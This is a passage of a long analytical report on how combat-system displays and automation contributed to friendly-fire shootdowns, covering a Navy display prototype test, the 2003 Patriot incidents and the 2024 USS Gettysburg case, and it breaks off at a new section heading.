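Morrison and colleagues tested the earlier version of the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in a CIC simulator in San Diego, focusing on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Every team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios had many targets, little time and several tracks whose intentions were unclear. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and conditions, trained the teams on both sets of displays and gave them two practice runs.

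At set times during each run, the researchers asked the team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with the choices of five independent experts. Experts also scored whether the team had warned threatening tracks, illuminated them with fire-control radar and taken defensive action as the rules of engagement required. The researchers also counted and sorted the voice messages.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
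|---|---|
| Critical tracks named | More at the early and middle checks, no difference at the late check |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference |
| Messages that exchanged sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of messages about critical tracks | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
| Queries about a track's location or its response to warnings | No difference |
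| Queries about ambiguous orders | Slightly more, but not statistically significant |

Earlier recognition of the critical tracks is the most useful of these results, because a captain who notices an aircraft sooner has more time to find out what it is. At the late check, the teams did equally well with their ordinary displays, perhaps because the important tracks had become obvious by then.

There was no difference in queries about location because the prototype was not linked to the map. An officer who selected a track on one display still had to find it on the other. The designers built a map into the next version.

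The result for warnings and illumination is harder to interpret. The designers had predicted that better-informed teams would take these provocative steps later, but the prototype made no difference to how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated. Several experts argued that these actions were poor measures, because a commander with a clear picture might reasonably hold back. They may be right, but they rejected the measures after the results were in, so these results cannot count in the prototype's favor.

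In their abstract, Morrison and colleagues report significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but their detailed results show no difference in the total number of these messages. Only messages about certain subjects, such as speed, altitude and IFF codes, decreased, and they give no significance tests for those decreases. They also conclude that the prototype contributed to greater confidence and lower workload, but they report no scores for either.

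Eight teams are a small sample, and the statistical tests may have treated it as larger than it was. The test on sensor-data messages has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired observations, so the researchers probably counted each team twice, even though two results from one team are not independent. The test value was 2.16, barely above the 2.13 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. With one pair of results per team, the threshold would have been 2.36, although averaging each team's runs would also have changed the test value. The researchers compared many measures and do not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

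The designers of the prototype also ran the test, and the observers who recorded where the officers were looking must have known when it was in use. The results may still be right, but an independent team should have repeated the test. The crews also had an extra screen when they used the prototype, so some of the benefit could have come from seeing more data at once rather than from the design of the modules. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the experiment cannot show whether the track profile, the evidence list or something else helped.

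The officers rated the prototype highly, at 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. In checks made once a minute, they were attending to it 66 percent of the time. Captains used it somewhat more than tactical action officers. Their use of it matters because Captain Rogers normally left his own CRO to his operators, and a better display could have helped him only if he had looked at it. Both groups found the graphic, quick-look modules easier to use than the text-heavy ones, especially the alerts list.

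The largest gap is that Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the teams fired on neutral or friendly aircraft, with or without the prototype. Officers rated the evidence list highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. The extra defensive actions are more relevant to what happened to Stark than to what happened on Vincennes. The prototype would plausibly have shown the Vincennes crew that the airliner was not descending, but the experiment did not test whether it would have stopped a crew from firing on one.

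### What should count as evidence?

Experienced Navy officers later raised a different criticism of the evidence list, that the software's rules for assessing and ranking threats were too simple. Liebhaber and Feher describe the studies that followed, which asked people with experience in Aegis CICs how they judged an aircraft.

The participants used 18 kinds of information, or cues, but usually needed six to 13 for one aircraft. The six most important, in order, were where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airway, and its radar emissions. On Vincennes, the crew connected the airliner with a military airfield, a military IFF code and warnings about F-14s, so the top three cues all suggested a threat before anyone considered altitude.

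Participants started with an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at and judged each cue by whether it fitted. When a cue did not fit, they showed no sign of switching to a different idea, but absorbed the cue into the one they had. In about 36 percent of these cases they offered an explanation for the conflict. For example, they might take an unexpected altitude as a sign of what the aircraft intended to do. These findings give scenario fulfillment some support from outside the Vincennes investigation, but they do not go as far as Fogarty's diagnosis, because the participants explained away correct data rather than reporting false numbers.

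Liebhaber and Feher turned the findings into a set of rules that work roughly as follows:

1. The software starts with a template for one type of aircraft, which contains the expected values and a basic threat rating.
2. It checks the six main cues. Each value raises or lowers the rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
3. An unexpected value also reduces the fit between the aircraft and the template.
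4. If all six values are as expected, the software stops. Otherwise it checks further cues until the fit returns to 100 percent or it has no more cues to check.

Researchers compared the software's threat ratings with those of 17 experienced people and found a correlation of 0.708, which means the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation (0.708² ≈ 0.5). The published significance level (p = 0.022) is consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points.

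Agreement with experienced crews is also a limited goal, because it doesn't show that the software's ratings are correct. Officers would probably recognize the reasoning of software that weighs evidence as crews do, but that software could also copy the crews' mistakes. If a crew gave it the wrong IFF code and the wrong template for Flight 655, it would start from the same error as the people on Vincennes.

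### The Multi-Modal Watchstation

The Navy's San Diego laboratory was by then also developing a complete new console, the Multi-Modal Watchstation. *Human-computer interaction for alert warning and attention allocation systems* (Obermayer and Nugent, 2000) describes a console with several flat screens that accepted speech, stylus and gesture input. It could also speak and place sounds around the operator. Several screens side by side could reduce the hooking and switching that had occupied the crew of Vincennes, although an operator can still look at only one screen at a time.

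The Navy wanted the new console to help fewer people handle more work, whereas the TADMUS designers had tried to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. In *Key user support technologies to optimize future command crew efficiency*, Osga and Van Orden (2000) connect the later work with the Navy's plans for smaller crews, whose members would supervise partly automated tasks instead of controlling weapons and sensors directly. They recommend organizing the workstation around tasks.

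In a case like Vincennes, a smaller crew could help or hurt. An altitude report would pass through fewer people, so there would be fewer chances for error. But there might also be no second officer free to check the report, a safeguard Crist thought Vincennes had lost. The 1996 experiment tested full teams with an extra display, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

In 2000 the watchstation was still in development. The laboratory intended its designs and software for future surface ships, and Obermayer and Nugent do not say that any ship was using them. The officers Liebhaber and Feher consulted in 2001 were still asking to replace the ordinary CRO with a window that showed a track's threat rating and history close to its symbol on the map.

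The altitude arrow, the track profile and the evidence list are therefore known only as features of a prototype. None of this work establishes that they were installed on an Aegis ship, then or by 2026. Newer consoles would not be evidence that they were, since a modern flat screen can still show altitude as a single number.

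## What did Patriot crews see before they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews trusted it. On USS Vincennes, by contrast, the computer had the correct altitude and the crew reported a wrong one. Reading the screen more carefully would have helped the Patriot crews only if something on it contradicted the classification.

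A track's class is assigned separately from its affiliation and records what kind of object the track represents, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on a radar's emissions). During the invasion of Iraq, whether a Patriot battery could fire depended largely on a track's class. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. It was there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which have a short range and fly in a high arc, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

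### A descending Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on March 23, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and fired.

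Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. A missile attacking a radar descends toward it, as does an aircraft whose runway lies in the same direction. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

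The board also judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. The Ministry of Defence doesn't mention anything on the console that would have shown the crew how closely the Tornado fit its classification.

### Behind the symbol

MIT Technology Review reported that the computers' conclusions appeared as icons on a screen at the control station. Bertuccelli adds that the console's lights were green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile, and that a crew could call up the flight history of an unknown track. He does not say whether the history was available for a track the software had already classified as a missile. The British summary does not record what data, if any, the crew looked at besides the symbol and the missing IFF reply.

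The Tornado's speed might have shown the crew that it was not an anti-radiation missile. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, argued that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about 2,000 feet per second. He put the Tornado's speed at little more than 800 feet per second. In ten seconds, the missile would cover about 3.3 nautical miles and the aircraft 1.3. An operator watching a symbol move across a map that covers tens of miles could easily miss that difference, but it would be obvious in a speed read-out.

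Postol's argument depends on the missile being a HARM. Criteria broad enough to cover missiles from around the world may have allowed much lower speeds, so the software may have applied its rules correctly. An operator would also have needed to know which speeds were implausible for a missile in Iraq. The board found that the crew had completed their training, but that the training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or recognizing false alarms.

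It is also unclear how long they had to check anything. The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, put the figure at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting Patriot to its operators. One figure may be the time available and the other the time the crew took, but neither source explains the difference. A minute would be enough to read a speed and look at the track's history, while ten seconds would leave little time for more than the symbol.

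It is also unclear what the crew did. According to the Ministry of Defence, they launched the missile. Bertuccelli believed that Patriot was in automatic mode in both shootdowns, in which case it would have launched unless the crew stopped it.

The British summary mentions the aircraft's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, but no recording from the battery. Postol inferred from the summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so nobody could reliably establish what the operators saw, but the summary does not state this. The public evidence of what the screen showed is weaker than for Vincennes, where analysts could compare memories with tapes.

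### The missing IFF reply

A missing IFF reply looks the same whether the object is a missile, an aircraft with a broken transponder or an aircraft whose codes the battery can't check. The Tornado probably had a fault in its IFF equipment, and the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification.

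The board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, but it also thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power. If the failure disabled every mode, loading the codes would have made no difference that night. The summary does not specify which modes the failure affected.

The missing reply may also have influenced the decision twice. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) gives an approximate timeline of events in the aircraft and the battery, in which the software classifies the Tornado as a missile, the IFF challenge goes unanswered, and the crew fires. The missing reply would have seemed to the crew to confirm the missile symbol, but it was already one of the criteria the software had used to classify the aircraft.

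A missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. A display could have helped by giving the reason for a missing reply when that reason was available. Unlike "no reply", "Mode 1 codes not loaded" would have warned the crew that one of their checks was not working.

The Tornado's crew lacked a warning too. They had checked their IFF switches, but some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. There were procedures for an aircraft without IFF, but a crew had to know about the fault to use them. The clearest display change to come out of the British inquiry was in the aircraft. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the Tornado so that every IFF failure would trigger the warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF after takeoff.

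### A battery on its own

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, which had proper voice and data links. They saw less of the surrounding airspace than a connected battery would have. The RAF board thought a wider picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected that the poor connection had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

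Changing the console's layout could not have shown crews tracks that never reached the battery. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defense systems could not reliably match one another's tracks, so even a full set of radios might not have solved the problem.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent. The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but considered the rules a contributory factor because they allowed self-defense based on a wrong classification. It also listed the classification criteria, firing doctrine, training and airspace planning as factors. Neither published finding names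 the console display as a cause.

### The F/A-18 and a ballistic missile that did not exist

On April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles destroyed his aircraft near Karbala. In this case the false track was of a ballistic missile, and it involved the battalion as well as the batteries.

According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control shelter, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected what it took for a missile and concluded that the missile was headed for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that they were seeing a missile.

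That confidence was partly misplaced. The battalion's shelter has no radar, so its agreement was not based on a separate observation of the object. The second battery had its own radar, but its similar equipment and software could have produced the same error. Matching symbols from the two batteries would be strong evidence only if the batteries were unlikely to make the same error.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director, who ran the battalion's shelter, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first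 available launcher fired.

| | Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the track represented | The F/A-18, which crews mistook for a missile | Nothing; radar interference produced a false track |
| Order from the battalion | Launch two missiles | Bring launchers to ready |
| Why the missile hit the F/A-18 | The crews were aiming at its track | The interceptor's own seeker found it while looking for a missile |
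| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

Hawley's version deserves weight because he had access to documents from the official inquiries. But he wrote in his 2007 review that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's account. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to determine exactly what had failed in these incidents.

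Patriot crews could plausibly have seen two kinds of false track. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied Patriot troops, recalled in an interview quoted by The Register that operators sometimes saw ballistic missiles that did not exist and at other times saw friendly aircraft marked as missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

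If the symbol represented the F/A-18, a crew could in principle have noticed that the displayed speed and height did not fit a ballistic missile. If it represented interference, those numbers might have looked entirely convincing, and the crew would have needed some sign that the radar data were poor, or a track from a different kind of radar for comparison.

### Could another display have prevented the launches?

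A clearer symbol would not have helped in either case, because the software had put the aircraft in the wrong category. A status display, which shows how the system has classified an object, would have shown the same wrong category. A recommendation display could have recommended firing because of it.

Showing crews the evidence might have worked better. For the Tornado, the display could have shown the aircraft's speed and recent path beside the values expected of an anti-radiation missile, the reason for the missing IFF reply, and how narrowly the track met the criteria. This would have given crews who doubted the system something to act on, but the RAF board described the Army's crews as trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of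 training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

Crews also may not have learned from their training or their screens how often a missile symbol would be false. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly aircraft, missile symbols can often be wrong even if the software very rarely misclassifies an aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles. If only one sortie in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, there would have been about four false tracks alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong.

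In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire automatically. He might not have given the order if his console had warned him that the batteries were in automatic mode and that making a launcher ready would start an engagement. Public accounts do not describe what his console showed at that moment.

But even a good warning would only have compensated for an awkward arrangement. The launchers' standby setting was being used as a safety catch, and taking them out of standby also fired the weapon. Separate steps for "ready" and "fire" would have protected the director even if he never looked at the warning.

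### Hawley on the Patriot interface

Hawley's main criticism was that Patriot's controls gave operators few ways to influence an engagement in automatic mode, short of stopping it. He traced the mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything that looked like an incoming missile could be treated as one. Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft, where ambiguous tracks were common.

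Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, had asked for the research. He worried about operators' "lack of cognizance" of their situation displays and their "absolute trust in automation". His remark suggests that the screens showed useful information that crews did not take in, but Hawley does not say what it was. Hawley was reluctant to blame the operators. He wrote that they had done what the Army taught them, and that earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders had left them poorly prepared to supervise the automated system.

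Several operational tests before the war showed that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training. Hawley found that early human-factors reviews focused on controls, display features and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. The reviewers treated Patriot as an ordinary manually operated system even as its crews became supervisors of automation. Checking the console's symbols would not necessarily have revealed the problem that led to the shootdowns.

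Hawley had a stake in this conclusion, because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns supported his case. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar one. It found Patriot's displays, operating philosophy, protocols and software poorly suited to the war, and asked for changes that would give operators more control. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not specify which displays needed changing or how.

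### New software and a new look

The Army tried to address the failures of 2003 with a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). During the operational test of PDB-6, it also tested a battalion fire coordination center, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, the center's larger team would take over firing decisions from the two operators in the battery's shelter.

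The unit trained until the summer of 2006 before the test. Hawley, whose team evaluated human performance in it, reported that crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. They also still faced dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. The unit had not reached its training goals, so the test could not separate faults in the new design from poor preparation. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for.

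According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Army tested a later version, PDB-7, with users from May 2012 to January 2013. Four years later, Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. By then the Army was teaching operators to question the system's classifications and had added oversight of firing decisions. Hawley gives no error rates to show how much either change helped.

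The console changed later. Around 2018, Defense News reported that Patriot's manufacturer was developing a visual control system with its "first new look in decades", along with a more compact command center. Bob Kelley, a manager at the company and former Patriot battalion commander, said that with the right communications he could control a unit in the Pacific from an exhibition in Alabama. His remark is about convenience and reach, and doesn't show whether an operator could spot a false missile any sooner on the new screen.

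The Army's successor command system, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), connects different radars and launchers in one network. The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated, which a network addresses, and a second type of radar could show that a track came from interference in the first. But a network can also spread a wrong classification to more consoles, as happened on a small scale when the battalion and two batteries shared a wrong classification of the F/A-18. Testers would have to give comparable crews the same false missile tracks on the old and new consoles, and count how many they fired on, to find out whether the newer systems prevent such errors.

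## What was missing from the screens on USS Gettysburg in 2024?

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen, were attacking the carrier's strike group with missiles and drones. Early on December 22 local time (between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on December 21), the cruiser fired two anti-aircraft missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The two crew members of the first jet, which was serving as an aerial tanker, ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

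The screens on Gettysburg showed the jets as "unknown" because the data that would have marked them as friends were missing. The crew in the CIC concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles. Investigators blamed Patriot's software for marking a Tornado as a missile in 2003, but no published account attributes the Gettysburg crew's conclusion to software.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation report on December 4, 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Passages quoted in the press name the faults in the ship's equipment but do not describe what each console showed, so part of the operators' view must be inferred from how the equipment works.

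### The faults as operators met them

A returning jet could get a friendly symbol on the cruiser's screens by answering an IFF challenge in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that followed Mode 4. It could also get one by reporting its own position and identity over Link 16, in a message called precise participant location and identification (PPLI). Gettysburg also used the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks.

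TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent IFF faults and separately mentions a problem with the Link 16 position reports. The last column of the table is inferred.

| Reported fault | What went wrong | What an operator would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | Marks from IFF replies did not update | An old mark some distance behind the aircraft |
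| Mode 5 video not displayed | Encrypted replies did not appear on the screen | A friendly jet that seemed not to answer |
| IFF not correlating with CEC | The system did not match replies to the shared tracks | A reply mark near a track that stayed "unknown" |
| Link 16 position reports missing | The jet's own report did not arrive or the ship did not use it | No friendly symbol, or one frozen at the last reported position |

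A stale mark is easy to misread. A jet flying at 300 knots covers five nautical miles in a minute, so a one-minute-old mark lies five miles behind it. An operator could mistake the mark for a second, friendly aircraft following an unknown one.

In a matching fault, the ship receives the correct IFF reply, but the operator may not find it where he looks. If the CRO still showed only matched replies, as it did in 1988, an operator who hooked the jet would have seen an empty IFF field, with the reply elsewhere on the screen. The investigators also listed "IFF spiral tracks", which may mean false tracks that curve across the display, though TWZ does not explain the term.

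Link 16 had failed completely that evening, from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It came back at least two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage does not explain why the jets had no friendly symbols at 11:25, but the fault in the position reports might. A data link can be connected and carry some tracks while individual aircraft are missing from it, and a crew that has just seen the link return has reason to think the problem is over.

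Two other sources of information were impaired. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser reduced the coverage of its main radar while its helicopter landed, and that the radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's early-warning aircraft, malfunctioned. The cruiser restored its coverage only shortly before it fired. If the jets were in the uncovered area, they would have appeared late, close to the carrier and with no record of where they had come from. A newly detected cruise missile would look much the same.

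### Silent aircraft and broken equipment

An IFF reply can fail to appear on the screen for several reasons. The transponder may not receive the challenge or answer it, the ship may not receive or decode the answer, or the computer may not match it to a track and draw it. Whichever step fails, the track shows no reply, just as a missile's track would.

A hidden fault in the ship's equipment can make a missing reply much weaker evidence that a track is a missile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 unidentified tracks approach the carrier over a long campaign, of which 900 are friendly jets and 100 are missiles. With healthy equipment, 2 percent of the jets show no reply. The operators then see 118 tracks without a reply, and 100 of them, or 85 percent, are missiles. If the ship's equipment then loses half of the replies that the other jets send, 459 jets and 100 missiles show no reply,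 and only 18 percent of the silent tracks are missiles. The screen looks identical in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault will still treat a missing reply as strong evidence of a missile.

An operator could tell a fault in a jet from a fault on the ship by looking at other aircraft. If one jet doesn't reply while the others do, the fault is probably in that jet, as it probably was in the Tornado that Patriot shot down. If several jets that normally reply all stop together, the fault is more likely to be on the ship. But an operator who has hooked one track is looking only at that track's data, and an intermittent fault makes the pattern harder to see because some replies still get through.

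### What would a display of system health have to show?

None of the published accounts describes what fault warnings the consoles on Gettysburg gave. A simple light for "IFF on" would not have been enough, because the equipment could send challenges normally while replies failed to reach the screen. The reported faults suggest what a useful display would need:

- For each track, the time since its last IFF reply and its last Link 16 position report. This would expose stale marks and frozen symbols.
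- For each IFF mode, the share of known friendly aircraft whose replies are reaching the screen. A sudden fall would point to the ship's own equipment.
- Replies that the computer has received but not matched, with a line to the nearest track.
- The area that the radar is not covering, and how long it has been uncovered.

The second item is a test of the whole chain, from the challenge to the screen, and it needs an aircraft whose identity the crew knows by other means. The crew could have used the ship's own helicopter as it approached to land. If its transponder was on and the console showed no Mode 5 reply, the crew would have had good reason to suspect their own equipment.

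The warning would also have to appear where operators make the judgment. A fault message on a technician's panel does not help someone looking at a hooked track with an empty IFF field. Showing "No reply: IFF unreliable" in that field would at least keep the operator from counting the missing reply as evidence of a missile. The crew would still have to ask the carrier or the air wing to identify the aircraft.

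Frequent faults would make such warnings less effective. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports, citing an unnamed account of the investigation, that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If that unconfirmed figure is right, a warning would have come on about every two hours, and operators might have begun to ignore it.

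### What the watch knew

The CIC crew changed shifts while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning at that moment. Several sailors told investigators that it often failed. TWZ adds that the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew had other false beliefs that a health display would not have corrected. Observers on Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believed that would expect an unidentified object flying toward the carrier to be hostile, even if they distrusted the IFF.

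This mistake began with the planning of that day's strikes on Yemen, in which Gettysburg took no part. Investigators found that people across the CIC watch did not understand when the jets would leave and return. When the Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern. A current list of airborne aircraft and their tasks might have helped the CIC more than another sensor display.

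The crew also had good reason to expect more missiles. A U.S. official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones during the fighting.

### Why investigators still faulted the decision

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to Hodges. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that Hodges had low situational awareness, that his CIC team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited him.

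The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, but the published excerpts do not list them. The excerpts also omit the jets' speeds and altitudes, so outsiders cannot check whether the numbers on the consoles were consistent with a cruise missile. Nothing published about Gettysburg identifies a specific reading that the crew could have checked, like the correct altitude shown on the CRO aboard USS Vincennes in 1988.

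At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer, who was not on the cruiser, noticed "blue tracks", the color for friends, on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. This is the best evidence that someone had the right information, because it shows that a friendly identification had reached at least one screen in the strike group at about the time of the first launch. Air Force Times does not report when the track turned blue, or whether it was also blue on Gettysburg's consoles.

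Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running its watch, took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch. He would have had very little time, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The slow response was more dangerous for the third jet, which the cruiser had targeted and could still have fired on.

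### Training, backup and the faulty equipment

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, names three contributing causes, all human: too little joint training between the cruiser and the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. The summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or displays.

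Good evidence supports the first cause. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. One strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out that something did not work and try something else. With more time together, the group might have discovered how badly the cruiser's systems were exchanging data with the carrier's aircraft, so the lack of training probably also left equipment faults undiscovered or unfixed.

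Commanders knew of some faults well before the shootdown. A Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted says that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units. The problems affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination. Air Force Times adds that the strike group left the repeated IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Commanders chose to have a ship with these faults run the group's air defense, and better teamwork in the CIC would only have compensated for that decision.

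Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organization RAND, treated the equipment as a bigger factor than the official summary does. He told Task & Purpose that the deficiencies in IFF and position reporting meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them. He also thought the watch was poorly trained and the order to fire was inappropriate. The Aviationist, however, writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which contradicts its own description of the IFF and radar problems.

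A comparison with other ships favors the Navy's emphasis. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault and did not shoot down American jets, something else must have mattered on Gettysburg. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how severe the fault was on each ship, and Gettysburg was also dealing with reduced radar coverage, a shift change and a Hawkeye aircraft with a faulty radar.

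Working IFF would probably have prevented the shootdown even with a poorly integrated crew, because the jets would have appeared as friends. A crew that knew the return plan and checked with the carrier could probably have prevented it even with failing IFF. Instead, equipment faults left the jets without friendly symbols, and the backup was too weak to correct the mistake in time. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports the finding that people up and down the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They could have been more skeptical, but the new watch apparently saw little on the screens to make them doubt the display.

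### Repairs and the cases of 2026

Hodges lost his command in January 2025. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. Officials said that they had worked with manufacturers to fix the IFF software, but that the wider cleanup of Aegis software was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

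The officials did not describe any change to the displays. Correcting the software should make missing replies less common, but without a display of system health, a crew that saw an empty IFF field would still have to find out from someone else whether the equipment was working.

Friendly fire destroyed three more American jets in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Schogol reported in *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident* that U.S. Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot down the F-15Es by mistake. All six crew members survived. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, summarized later press reports suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Officials had not confirmed this. If the reports are correct, the mistake happened in a cockpit, which has different displays from a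 ship or a Patriot battery. Neither article includes findings about what the shooter's displays showed, and the investigation was still open when they were published.

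## How should a symbol say friend, hostile or unknown?

A few simple shapes, backed by color, let operators find friends, hostiles and unknowns on a busy screen. Navies have had more trouble designing symbols for the identities in between, such as "suspect". A symbol also doesn't show why someone gave a track its identity, and that reason matters most when the identity is wrong.

### The Naval Tactical Data System symbols

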